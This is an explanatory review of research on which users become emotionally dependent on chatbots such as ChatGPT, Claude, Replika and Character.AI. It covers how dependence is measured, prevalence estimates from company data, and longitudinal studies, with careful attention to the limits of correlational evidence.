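# Which users are most susceptible to emotional dependence on chatbots, and why

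## What emotional dependence on a chatbot means and how it is measured

Emotional dependence on a chatbot means needing the chatbot for comfort or emotional stability, and feeling distress when it is unavailable. Companion chatbots, such as Replika or the characters on Character.AI, are designed for social or romantic interaction. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have many uses, and some people use them for company too. Most users of either kind never become dependent. Research on those who do is new, and psychologists still disagree about what to call the problem, how to measure it and whether it counts as an addiction. Two studies that measure different things under the same name can easily identify different users as most at risk.

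Two invented colleagues, Nora and Piet, each open ChatGPT about twenty times a day, so a log of how often they open it would not distinguish them. Nora uses it to check her phrasing when she translates manuals and to plan her meals in the evening. When the service goes down for an afternoon, she swears at the screen and gets out a dictionary. Piet writes to it mostly about how he feels. He messages it before and after difficult phone calls, and he has stopped ringing his sister, whom he used to talk to about these things. During the same outage he cannot settle, reloads the page every few minutes and goes home early.

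Nora and Piet both use the chatbot frequently, but only Piet is emotionally dependent. Both might count as heavy users, meaning people near the top of a platform's or study's distribution of use, but we can't tell much about either of them from that alone. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that similar amounts of use can go with casual enjoyment, occasional reassurance or a central role in managing emotions. Nora also relies on the chatbot, meaning she hands tasks and some judgments over to it. That can be sensible if the tool does the job well, but it becomes over-reliance when she stops checking the results.

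Attachment is milder than Piet's dependence. An attached user feels close to a chatbot, enjoys its company and would miss it, but gets through the evening without it. Problematic use means that a person finds the use hard to control and it interferes with the rest of their life. Someone who role-plays with Character.AI characters until three in the morning, has twice tried to stop and keeps turning up late for work has this problem, even if losing any one character wouldn't upset them. Piet may be developing it too, but a person can need a chatbot every night for comfort and still keep a job and friends.

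Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, classifies chatbot use by what people want (help with tasks, or a relationship) and, separately, by how well they control their use. Yan acknowledges that nobody has tested the scheme on data yet, but it does explain why either attachment or dependence can easily occur without the other. Yan also uses the word "dependence" more strictly than many researchers, only for cases with impaired control or harm to daily life.

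### The questionnaires

Researchers cannot observe need directly, so they mostly ask people to rate statements about themselves. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial of ChatGPT run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The trial measured emotional dependence with five statements, paraphrased here: I feel a terrible emptiness when the chatbot becomes distant; I could not bear to lose access to it; I need mine more than other people need theirs; I always need it to be available; I think I am emotionally dependent on it. Participants rated each statement from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), and the score is the average.

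The statements come from the Affective Dependence Scale (ADS-9), which Sirvent-Ruiz (2022) developed to measure dependence on other people. The scale was tested on 762 participants, of whom 212 were emotionally dependent, 272 had an addiction without emotional dependence and 278 came from the general population. It has two parts, craving and submission. Craving covers an urgent need for the other person and disturbed states of mind. Submission covers giving way to the other person and putting up with being subjugated. Fang and colleagues kept the craving part and replaced the person in its statements with a chatbot.

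That simplification is reasonable, but it leaves out part of dependence. Earlier research on Replika, which Fang and colleagues cite, found that dependent users often see the chatbot as having needs and feelings that they must look after. A user who stays up late so as not to disappoint a companion is showing something closer to submission than to craving, and the five statements would largely fail to measure it. The rewording also makes some statements unclear. For example, a ChatGPT user rating how it feels when the chatbot becomes distant might be thinking of a colder tone after an update, a refusal, or something else.

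Other researchers have tried to handle this more carefully. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, a study of adolescents, adapted a craving scale about close relationships by removing the romantic wording. Five experts agreed almost completely that the new items were relevant and clear. But their agreement is about the wording, and cannot show that high scorers are the people who would be unable to cope during an outage.

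Scores on the trial's five statements also cluster near the bottom of the five-point scale. The average after the first week was 1.45, so most participants disagreed with most of the statements. In a study of ordinary users, "higher emotional dependence" on a scale like this will often mean that some people disagreed a little less firmly, not that the group was full of people like Piet.

The same trial measured problematic use with the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale, which Yu, Chen and Yang published in 2024. Its eleven statements cover persistent thoughts about the chatbot, opening it without meaning to, anxiety or irritability without access, spending increasing time on it, failed attempts to cut down, lost interest in other activities, procrastination, continued use despite problems, lost sleep, hiding the extent of use from others, and using the chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety.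 Most of these resemble the proposed criteria for gaming disorder. In the *Adaptation Study of the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale into Turkish* (2026), 301 adults completed a translated version, and those who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the rest.

One of those eleven statements, about anxiety or irritability without access, describes much the same distress that defines emotional dependence, so the two scales partly overlap. Another, about relieving helplessness or anxiety, is easier for people with a lot of anxiety to agree with. The measured correlation between anxiety and problematic use will therefore be somewhat larger than it should be.

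Other scales measure attachment to AI. A team at Waseda University in Japan based the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale (EHARS) on two concepts from research on human relationships. Attachment anxiety is a lasting tendency to fear rejection and seek reassurance in close relationships, and attachment avoidance is a lasting tendency to keep emotional distance and avoid relying on others. On the EHARS, a person high in anxiety toward AI wants emotional reassurance from it and fears that its responses will fall short, while a person high in avoidance prefers to keep emotional distance from it. Nearly 75% of the team's participants turned to AI for advice and about 39% saw it as a constant, dependable presence, but these are not counts of people who were dependent. Anxiety toward an AI, which the EHARS measures, is also easy to confuse with anxiety toward other people, which is the trait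 that might make someone susceptible to dependence.

### When practical reliance looks like emotional need

Many questionnaires combine practical and emotional reliance in one score. *Problematic generative AI use and mental health risks among Chinese university students* uses an eight-item scale adapted mainly from measures of internet and smartphone overuse. The items cover loss of control, failed attempts to cut down, compulsive checking, academic avoidance, reduced independent thinking and emotional dependence, and are added into one total. A student who lets a chatbot write every essay can therefore get the same total as a student who cannot sleep without talking to one. The scale has a Cronbach's alpha of 0.91 out of a maximum of 1, which means that people's answers to the different items are closely correlated, but correlated items can still measure different things.

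The eight-item AI Chatbot Dependence Scale also combines different problems in a single score. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* describes them as excessive trust in the chatbot's answers, compulsive consultation and difficulty functioning without it. The scale has no clinical cut-off, so no score, or percentage derived from it, marks the point at which a person becomes "dependent".

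People who say they are dependent on chatbots do not necessarily score as dependent on the standard scales. In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 people in the United States aged 18 to 25 who used a chatbot at least once a week. Of these, 74 agreed that they were dependent on AI chatbots, but they mostly disagreed with the statements on the standard dependence and problematic-use scales. Their typical response to the statement that they were emotionally dependent was the lowest available, the same as among the other 216. The 74 typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, but the length of their sessions did not set them apart. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for anything like companionship.

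These young adults described dependence as constant use, saving effort and handing over their thinking, with examples such as passing a maths class, planning a day and deciding where to eat. Some described emotional need, including one who felt unable to calm down from anxiety without talking to a chatbot. But for most of the 74, "dependent" seems to have meant something closer to Nora's practical reliance than to Piet's emotional need.

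Milton and colleagues' results for individual statements show the same pattern. The more plainly emotional the wording, the more weakly agreement correlated with calling oneself dependent. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the correlation was 0.50 for always needing chatbots to be available, 0.39 for being emotionally dependent on them, and 0.34 for feeling empty when one becomes distant. The differences are small and nobody tested them. Still, a programmer on a deadline could agree that a chatbot must always be available without being emotionally attached to it, and several studies count that statement toward their "emotional dependence" score.

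This may explain a puzzling result from the OpenAI and MIT trial. Time spent with the chatbot was more strongly associated with emotional dependence among participants assigned to impersonal topics, such as budgeting, than among those free to choose their own. Fang and colleagues suggest that these users may have come to rely on the chatbot for decisions and problem-solving, a cognitive dependence that involves little direct emotional support.

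Wei, Chueng and Liu (2026), in *Measuring AI-Chatbot Emotional Dependence*, tested a five-item scale on 5,855 participants, intended to separate emotional dependence from task use and time spent. They also found that the scale works the same way for both sexes and across stages of schooling, which is necessary for comparing boys with girls or younger pupils with older ones. Few existing studies had such a scale.

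Which users appear susceptible depends on the kind of dependence a study measures. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies and found that "dependence", "addiction" and "over-reliance" were used interchangeably, often with a questionnaire that did not match the study's own definition. One study described as being about reliance was actually about emotional bonding. The reviewers then regrouped the studies by what each had actually measured. Younger age and male gender appeared as risk factors in studies that used an addiction framework, while academic stress was associated with cognitive reliance. Emotional dependence was associated with loneliness, anxious attachment and anthropomorphism (attributing human qualities such as feelings or intentions to a machine). Loneliness also appeared in the addiction studies, so the risk factors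 overlap, but pooling all 37 studies would give a confused picture of who is at risk.

### Whether it is an addiction

Psychiatry has a precedent for treating a technology habit as a disorder. As *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* notes, the International Classification of Diseases includes gaming disorder, and the American diagnostic manual, the DSM-5-TR, lists Internet Gaming Disorder as a condition for further study. Neither has an entry for chatbot dependence.

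Some addiction researchers think it should stay that way for now. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming "AIholic"*, see the talk of "ChatGPT addiction" as one more in a long series of panics over new technology. They counted at least four scales for it, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders. This approach is somewhat circular, because some people will score high on the borrowed criteria whether or not those criteria are right for chatbot use. A doctoral student who spends more time on ChatGPT each month and thinks about it often will score points for preoccupation and escalating use, even if the student is doing very well.

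Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues argue that a behaviour should be called addictive only when there is convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and difficulty functioning in daily life. They found no such evidence for chatbots. They worry that mislabelling chatbot use as addiction could lead to treatment for people who do not need it and heavy regulation of tools that benefit many people. A later narrative review, *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, which covers work up to January 2026, also does not treat the problem as an established diagnosis.

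Researchers on the other side have studied users' own accounts. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) found three patterns: escape into role-play, attachment to a chatbot as a companion, and endless questions and answers. In response to the worry about over-diagnosis, they point out that leaving real problems undiagnosed also does harm. *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026), the University of British Columbia's summary of the study, adds that the habit was affecting people's daily lives. Other interview-style studies of adolescents and young adults describe distress resembling withdrawal, a need for increasing use, failed attempts to cut down, and relapse.

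These accounts provide some of the evidence the critics ask for. They describe people who delete an app, reinstall it and lose sleep over it, which makes it hard to deny that some users have impaired control. But the accounts cannot show how common such cases are, because the people who write about chatbot addiction are mostly those who believe they have it. They also cannot show that the chatbot caused the problems, which may have begun before the person started using it. The critics seem right that the questionnaires do a poor job of distinguishing enthusiasts from people in difficulty, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that no users are in difficulty.

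Researchers can study susceptibility to emotional dependence without an agreed diagnostic name for it. They can ask who loses control of their chatbot use or who cannot cope during an outage.

### What a correlation can and cannot show

If a survey finds that lonelier people score higher on emotional dependence, there are three possible explanations. Loneliness, the felt gap between the social connection a person has and the connection they want, could lead to dependence, because a person with nobody to talk to finds a chatbot that always answers and comes to need it. Dependence could also make people lonelier, as it might for Piet, who no longer rings his sister. Or something else, such as a divorce or depression, could cause both. More than one of these explanations can be true, and it is quite possible that loneliness and dependence increase each other. The same three explanations apply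 to any other trait that goes with dependence, such as anxious attachment or low mood.

A cross-sectional study, which measures everything at one time, cannot show which of these explanations is right. Researchers often try to rule some out with a regression, which yields a coefficient, written as β, for how much the outcome differs with a one-step difference in a predictor when other measured factors are equal. "Standardized" coefficients count those steps in standard deviations, so that scales of different lengths can be compared. A regression cannot account for factors that were not measured, such as the divorce if nobody asked about it. Some papers also fit a chain, in which social anxiety raises loneliness and loneliness raises problematic use. Yan points out that fitting a chain to answers from a single day does not establish that any link came before the next.

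A longitudinal study, which measures the same people more than once, can show which change came first, though a hidden third cause can still be at work. Randomly assigning people to different versions of a chatbot deals with hidden causes much better. This works for testing a product's voice or tone, but researchers cannot randomise a person's loneliness or childhood, so evidence on personal characteristics will always rely partly on observation. *Is generative AI use causing mental health problems?* (Montag and Becker, 2026) adds that psychiatric problems generally grow out of many genetic and environmental factors at once, so a search for a single cause is likely to disappoint.

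Yan reviewed 51 peer-reviewed records on dependence and related concepts. Only 22 reported original findings about users; the others dealt with concepts, earlier literature or the design of scales. Of the 22, sixteen gave only weak evidence about causal direction, six gave moderate evidence, and none supported a firm causal model. Yan graded the studies alone, kept no full record of the searches and left out preprints, so another reader might well grade a few studies differently. The overall conclusion would probably hold, because so much of this literature consists of one-off surveys. The samples are also narrow. Of the 37 studies that Dagnino and colleagues reviewed, 20 used college or university students and 17 came from China.

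A group can have many dependent members because many of them use chatbots for company (exposure) or because those who do are unusually likely to become dependent (susceptibility). For example, if 400 of 1,000 teenagers talk to a companion chatbot and 5% of those users become dependent, the group has 20 dependent members. If only 100 of 1,000 recently widowed people try one but 20% of those users become dependent, that group also has 20. A survey of the whole population would correctly find dependence equally common in both groups, while a survey of users would correctly find the widowed at four times the risk.

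It is therefore worth checking which kind of survey each study used. Most of these studies recruit current users, so they mainly provide evidence about susceptibility. Even that evidence is incomplete, because the samples leave out people who tried a chatbot and lost interest. If lonely people tend to keep using chatbots and contented people tend to stop, comparisons among the remaining users will be distorted. The OpenAI and MIT trial avoided part of this problem by requiring every participant to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Differences between its participants therefore cannot come from whether they took up a chatbot, but participants could still choose to use it for longer, and some used it much longer than others.

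## How many users show signs of dependence

In October 2025 OpenAI used its records, which include people who would never answer a survey, to estimate how many users might be too attached to ChatGPT. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put the figure at about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* cited more than 800 million weekly users, and 0.15% of 800 million is 1.2 million people.

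It is harder to work out how many of the 1.2 million are emotionally dependent. OpenAI was looking for concerning patterns of use, such as possible signs that someone is exclusively attached to the model at the expense of their relationships, well-being or obligations. But it described what it found as "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment", which could be much milder. Neither description mentions distress when the chatbot is unavailable. OpenAI also didn't explain how many such messages a person had to send to count towards the 0.15%.

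If the two percentages count the same signs, we can roughly estimate how often these users' messages show attachment. If the 0.15% of users each send as many messages as the average user, about a fifth of their messages must show signs of attachment to account for the 0.03%. If they send five times as many, which seems more likely for people attached to a chatbot, the share drops to one in 25. In both cases, most of what they write to ChatGPT probably looks ordinary.

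Something this rare is also easy to overcount. If 1,000 people in every million were heavily attached, software might find 800 of them while wrongly flagging one in a thousand of everyone else. It would then make about 1,000 wrong flags, so more than half of the people it flagged would not be heavily attached. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases, and it warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved.

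The estimate could also be too low. Piet writes to ChatGPT about his phone calls, and if he never mentions how much he needs it, the software may miss his dependence. A weekly figure also leaves out anyone who was attached in March and had stopped by October, so the number affected over a whole year is probably higher. The 1.2 million is good evidence that the number is large in absolute terms, but the true figure could easily be half or twice that.

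OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) raised the number of weekly users to more than 900 million but gave no new estimate of attachment. At the old rate, about 1.35 million of them would show signs of it. There is little reason to assume that rate still holds, because OpenAI published it together with a model update meant to change these conversations. The company estimated that the update had cut undesirable responses to emotionally reliant users by about 80%.

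### OpenAI's study of heavy voice users

An earlier study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), found that emotional use is spread unevenly. The study ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations, mostly from late 2024. Each classifier is a language model that checks for one specific thing, such as whether the user seems distressed that the chatbot was unavailable, or whether the chatbot calls the user by a pet name. To protect users' privacy, no human read the conversations.

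The researchers arranged 25 classifiers in two layers. Five broad ones checked for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and possible dependence. The other 20 checked for more specific signs, and each ran only if a related broad classifier had returned a positive result. This saved a great deal of computing on unrelated requests, such as those for recipes and code. The classifiers produced about 36 million classifications in total. OpenAI's summary of the study mentions nearly 40 million "interactions", which seems to be a count of classifications rather than conversations.

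A positive result doesn't mean that a user is dependent. The classifiers detect emotional content, some of which a dependent user would write. But thanking the chatbot for being there is enough to count as affectionate language, and many people are polite to software.

To find heavy users, the researchers looked at Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people have spoken conversations with ChatGPT. They placed anyone who was among the 1,000 most active voice users on a given day in a group of "power users" for the rest of the study. A random sample of voice users served as a control group.

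Both groups saw an 11-question pop-up survey, which 2,333 controls and 1,743 power users answered. Their answers were surprisingly similar. Power users were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend and to expect to be upset if its voice or personality changed, but only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. The survey may have missed some of the most attached people, because answering was voluntary and the pop-up appeared only on the website, while voice mode was at first available only on phones.

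The conversations themselves differed more. Power users triggered every classifier more often than controls did, and triggered some classifiers more than twice as often. Phang and colleagues then focused on about 6,000 power users who had more than 80% of their conversations in English. For each classifier, they calculated the share of each person's conversations that triggered it and ranked people from the lowest share to the highest.

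For most classifiers, most of these heavy users triggered them in less than 1% of their conversations or never. Only users in the top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few at the very top did so in at least half of their conversations. An average would hide these few almost completely. If 99 users trigger a classifier in 0.5% of their conversations and one user does so in 60%, the average is about 1.1%, which gives little sign that anyone triggers it often.

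This was the top tenth of a group already chosen for extreme use, so the result does not mean that a tenth of ChatGPT users talk to it this way. Voice users are also unusual. In a separate comparison of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers flagged voice conversations three to ten times as often as text ones. This is probably because people who want an emotional conversation choose voice, since the difference was not clear in the randomized trial, where the researchers assigned who used voice.

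Survey answers provide some evidence that the classifiers measure something real. About 400 of the English-speaking power users had also answered the survey, and those who called ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. But long conversations offer more chances for a false alarm, and heavy users tend to have long conversations. When the team corrected for this in the trial's data, the heaviest users still triggered the classifiers more often than other users, but the difference was smaller.

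The researchers also followed the power users for up to three months. For the roughly half with at least 14 days of use, they calculated the share of each day's conversations that triggered a classifier and fitted a straight line to those daily shares. Most users' lines were flat or falling, and the flat ones included those of people who never triggered the classifier. A small minority of users showed a clear rise.

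The data don't justify labelling these three groups recovered, stable and getting worse. Piet's line could rise for two months because his sister moved abroad, because an update made ChatGPT warmer, or because he discovered that it is good at this sort of conversation, and the line would look the same in each case. Phang and colleagues say they had too little information about users to distinguish the effect of the model from that of events in people's lives.

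The falling lines are ambiguous for other reasons too. People entered the group on a day of exceptionally heavy voice mode use, so the researchers probably started following some of them when they were unusually upset and would have calmed down anyway. The share of emotional conversations can also fall while their number stays the same. Someone who has five a day and starts using ChatGPT for work might go from five in ten to five in twenty, and appear half as emotionally involved.

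### Supportive conversations with Claude

Anthropic, the company behind Claude, has mostly counted conversations rather than users. Its *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) started with about 4.5 million conversations, removed those in which people were writing stories or other content, and looked for personal exchanges with an emotional or psychological purpose. These made up 2.9% of the total. Most were about coaching or relationship advice, while companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5%.

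Some of the longer conversations began as coaching or counselling and turned into companionship. People also tended to sound slightly more positive at the end of a conversation than at the beginning. That may be a good sign, but it is weak evidence about dependence, because someone who returns every night for comfort would appear in the data as a series of separate, pleasant conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not analyse individual users or follow anyone over time, and that it had not yet studied whether positive conversations lead to dependence.

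More recent figures show that asking chatbots for personal advice is common. In a sample from March and April 2026, Anthropic found that people asked what they should do in their own lives in about 38,000 of 639,000 conversations (6%). The figure for ChatGPT may be about 15%, with nearly half of those conversations concerning relationships and other interpersonal problems, according to an internal OpenAI document that the New York Times obtained (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*). These figures don't measure dependence, since someone might ask ChatGPT whether to accept a job offer and soon forget the conversation.

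Anthropic has come closest to measuring dependence in *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI can weaken people's control over their own lives. Claude models rated 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, using separate scales for attachment and for reliance and dependency, each from none to severe. Mild dependency means habitual checking, or some discomfort without the AI. Moderate dependency means distress when the AI is unavailable and difficulty functioning without it. This is close to emotional dependence, although it could also cover someone whose problem is practical. At the severe level, users write that they cannot get through the day without the AI.

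Severe attachment and severe dependency each appeared in more than one conversation in 10,000. Both were rarer than severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, which appeared in about one in 300. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a rate of one in 10,000 would mean 10,000 such conversations daily, but this rate doesn't measure how many different people were having them.

The ratings are also less precise than they appear. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a model that confused habitual checking with real distress would still pass this test. Sharma and colleagues also found signs of an increase between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations on which users had chosen to send feedback. They are rightly cautious about this finding, because the people who send feedback may have changed over that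 year.

### Companion apps

People use Replika and Character.AI for company, so signs of attachment should be much more common there. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied chat histories that adult users of the two apps had donated to an earlier research project. They excluded 41 transcripts that were pure storytelling, because the feelings a user expresses in character may not be their own. That left 114 transcripts from 110 people.

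The team drew on 44 earlier studies to list 14 behaviours that might indicate emotional overreliance. These behaviours include seeking comfort from the chatbot, letting it settle emotional questions, claiming that nothing else can meet one's needs, and becoming distressed when it stops playing its role. A separate list had 35 kinds of harm, which counted only if they were connected to the chatbot, so a user who merely told it about losing a job would not count as harmed. Between three and five people labelled each transcript, and a label was kept if most of them agreed. Their agreement before any discussion was reasonably good, typically 0.76 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

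Of the 114 transcripts, 72 (63.2%) contained at least one sign of overreliance, and 12 (10.5%) contained observable harm.

The first figure, 63.2%, is much too high to use as an estimate of dependence, because Nguyen and colleagues say that no single behaviour on their list shows that someone is dependent. The most common behaviour by far, found in 58 of the 72 transcripts, was treating the chatbot as a real companion. One user did this by asking a character about its life as a spy and offering to listen. The next most common was telling the chatbot about one's private life. The label for emotional dependence applied to 16 transcripts, or 14% of all 114, and required only that the person turned to the chatbot for comfort, not that they would suffer without it. Only five transcripts had a user expressing no need to talk to other people.

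The 12 cases of harm also vary widely. One was a short chat that went badly because the user and the character did not share a sense of humour. In another, a user told their chatbot partner that they felt guilty about not making more time for it. This looks like the submissive side of dependence, which the questionnaire in the OpenAI and MIT trial does not cover. A third user was sad to be confiding in an AI because they felt they had nobody else.

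As on ChatGPT, a few people accounted for most of the signs of dependence. About 9.8% of users' messages contained one, and 61% of those messages came from five transcripts.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether three openly available language models could detect the 14 behaviours. For 12 of the behaviours, at least one combination of models and instructions achieved an F1 score of at least 0.70 and also performed well on messages without the behaviour. The F1 score combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of real cases found, and a perfect score is 1.

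The models would almost certainly do worse in real use. The test sets contained one real example for every four other messages, but users claimed that only the chatbot would do in about one of every 800 messages. When a behaviour is that rare, even a good detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones, as in the example of the million ChatGPT users. The researchers also used the same transcripts to pick the best of many arrangements for each behaviour, which tends to make the results look better than they should. No model found two of the behaviours, not needing other people and returning compulsively to the chatbot. Both hardly ever appeared in the transcripts, so the test was weak, but they are among the most important behaviours for recognising dependence.

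The roughly 400-fold difference between 63.2% and OpenAI's 0.15% doesn't show how much more common signs of dependence are on companion apps, mainly because the two teams looked for such different things. OpenAI looked for signs of attachment that crowds out the rest of a person's life, while for Nguyen and colleagues it was enough that a user confided in the chatbot about their family. OpenAI also counted people over a single week, whereas some of the transcripts cover months, which leaves far more time for at least one sign to appear.

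The figures also cover different groups of people. ChatGPT's weekly users include huge numbers of people who use it only for practical tasks, such as finding a recipe. The transcripts came from people who had joined a study about their attachment to chatbots and were willing to share their private conversations, and the researchers had already removed pure storytelling. Comparing the shares of messages (9.8% against 0.03%) has the same problems.

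A fair comparison would apply the same labels to random samples from both kinds of product. Dependence is probably still more common among users of companion apps, because people go there for companionship, but these studies cannot show how much more common.

### What the records leave out

Company records can help count users who show signs of dependence, but they are rather poor for explaining who is susceptible. Phang and colleagues note that ChatGPT did not collect much of the information they wanted to account for, such as users' gender or prior familiarity with AI. OpenAI did not break down its 0.15% figure by age, sex or any other characteristic. A classifier can detect loneliness, an anxious attachment style or a history of depression only if the user writes about it, so it would miss a lonely person who uses ChatGPT only for spreadsheets.

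The records also contain nothing about life away from the chatbot unless the user brings it up. Piet's messages would show that he writes before and after difficult phone calls, but perhaps not that he has stopped ringing his sister. If he moved his evening conversations to Replika, he would look like a recovered heavy user in OpenAI's data.

In February 2026 Anthropic started a pilot in which outside researchers write a fixed set of questions and Claude answers them for a sample of conversations. That should allow more independent checks, but the answers can still only be based on what people typed. To find out which users are susceptible, researchers need to connect the conversations to facts about the person, with that person's consent. Researchers have done a little of this with the roughly 400 ChatGPT users who had both survey answers and classified conversations, but nearly all the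 survey's questions were about how those users felt towards ChatGPT.

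## What happens to heavy users over time

Follow-up studies can provide some of the information missing from company records, because researchers can ask people about their friends, moods and control over their chatbot use. The main follow-up studies measure use on a scale from light to heavy, with no cut-off for heavy users, and examine whether people who use chatbots more fare worse.

In the studies where people used a chatbot as much as they liked, those who used it more tended to be somewhat worse off. People showed little sign of becoming dependent in the studies where researchers told them to use one.

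### Four weeks of ChatGPT

The largest of these studies is the trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished, and randomly assigned participants to nine conditions. Each condition paired one way of communicating with ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with one kind of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). Participants assigned personal or impersonal conversations received a new prompt each day. Over 28 days, the 981 who finished produced more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day.

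Fang and colleagues detected no significant effect of the condition a person was assigned to on loneliness, socializing, emotional dependence or problematic use. The first version of their paper, from March 2025, reported effects of both voice and topic, but these no longer appear in the abstract of the revised version, which supersedes it. The first version also reported a stronger link between time spent and dependence among participants with impersonal topics, a finding that is now unconfirmed but worth checking. With about 330 people in each of the text and voice groups, the trial could have missed a small effect of voice but would probably have detected a large one.

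Whatever their experimental condition, participants who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT had consistently worse outcomes, though the extra use may not have caused them. They were lonelier, had less contact with other people, and showed more emotional dependence and problematic use. These associations were small. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, put the coefficients between −0.06 and 0.03, and note that a sample this large can detect associations that reflect only small changes in people's behaviour or experience.

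The researchers randomized the voice and the topic but let participants choose how much to use ChatGPT above the daily minimum, so the trial does not show that heavy use makes people dependent. A break-up, for example, could have made someone both lonelier and keener to talk to ChatGPT. Fang was wary of people concluding from the results that more use necessarily does harm, according to MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*.

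The trial also cannot distinguish people who were already emotionally dependent on ChatGPT when they joined from people who became dependent within the first week, because it first measured dependence at the end of that week. It presumably waited because the questions make little sense to someone who has yet to use the chatbot. If most of the effect of use comes early, the trial may also understate that effect.

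The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot. On average, participants became very slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialized very slightly less, but they might have done so anyway. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, counts the trial among the strongest evidence for the worry that chatbots replace human company, but lists the missing comparison group as a limitation. The missing group matters less when comparing heavier and lighter users, because something like a cold month that kept everyone indoors would have affected both.

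The people who dropped out could have shifted the results in either direction. Some might well have quit because they found ChatGPT dull, and others because they were alarmed at how much they had begun to use it.

### A year on Character.AI

Four weeks is also a short time for dependence to develop. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year. It surveyed 1,182 adults in the United States who had used the app for more than a month and had talked to at least three characters. About half had been using it for over a year, so the study mostly began partway through people's use of the app. It recorded how intensively they used chatbots (how far chatting had become part of everyday life), whether they used them for companionship, and how much they disclosed about themselves. It also asked six questions about well-being, covering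 topics such as life satisfaction, loneliness and support from others. None of the measures was a scale of emotional dependence, so the study provides limited evidence about people like Piet.

Of the 1,182 participants, 439 answered a second survey an average of 12 months later. By then 108 of them, about a quarter, had stopped using the app. People who had used it more intensively at the start were more likely to have continued, and the odds nearly doubled with each standard deviation of intensity. Those who had first named companionship as their main purpose were no more likely to continue than people who had come for entertainment, out of curiosity or to get things done.

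A year later, the typical heavy user was still using the app more than most people, but had moved about halfway back towards the average. The standardized coefficient linking intensity of use at the two surveys was 0.43, so the model would put someone who was one standard deviation above the average at the first survey 0.43 standard deviations above it at the second, other measured factors being equal. This fits the records of heavy ChatGPT voice users, most of whom showed flat or falling signs of emotional involvement.

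Intensive use at the start also predicted more use for companionship (β = 0.32) and more self-disclosure (β = 0.28) a year later, after Zhang and colleagues controlled for initial levels of both. These figures suggest that someone who spends all evening writing adventure stories with a character, without discussing their own life, is more likely to be confiding in a character the following year than someone who does the same for ten minutes at lunch. People who started out using the app for companionship also used it more intensively later. Early self-disclosure predicted neither more intensive use nor more use for companionship.

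Among the 331 people who kept using chatbots, the number who described the relationship at least partly in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. Some of that increase may come from people listing more kinds of use the second time. The share who specifically described a supportive companion rose only slightly, from 40.2% to 42.3%.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether chatbot use harmed well-being. Heavy use at the first survey had no significant direct link with well-being at the second. But they found an indirect link, in which early use predicted later use and later use went with lower well-being. Multiplying the coefficients for these two steps gives an indirect link of −0.03 for intensity and −0.02 for both companionship and self-disclosure.

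They also tested whether more intensive chatbot use was linked to lower well-being through less time with other people. More intensive use at the second survey was associated with less time spent with others in person (β = −0.17), and more time in person was associated with higher well-being (β of about 0.14). Multiplying these gives an indirect association of about −0.02.

These numbers are tiny. Participants' life satisfaction ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so if the −0.02 applied to life satisfaction, a person one standard deviation above average in intensity would rate their life about 0.03 of a point lower. Nobody would notice that difference in themselves. An average can hide a few people whose lives narrowed a great deal, as it did in the ChatGPT records, but this study did not pick them out.

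The paper's subtitle says that sustained companionship "predicts" lower well-being through less human interaction, but the evidence doesn't support a claim that strong. The first survey did not ask about time spent with people in person. The measures of use, social contact and well-being in that second chain all come from the same survey, so that part of the longitudinal study works much like a cross-sectional one. The question about time in person would also miss some of the contact that matters. For example, Piet's time with people in person did not change when he stopped ringing his sister.

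The claim that lower in-person contact "mainly" explains the link calls for caution for another reason. After Zhang and colleagues accounted for contact, the coefficient between intensity of use and well-being was −0.06, more than twice the −0.02 attributed to contact. The −0.06 fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.074), so the true value may be zero, but it is still the researchers' best estimate. These figures suggest that lost time with people accounts for perhaps a quarter or a third of a weak association.

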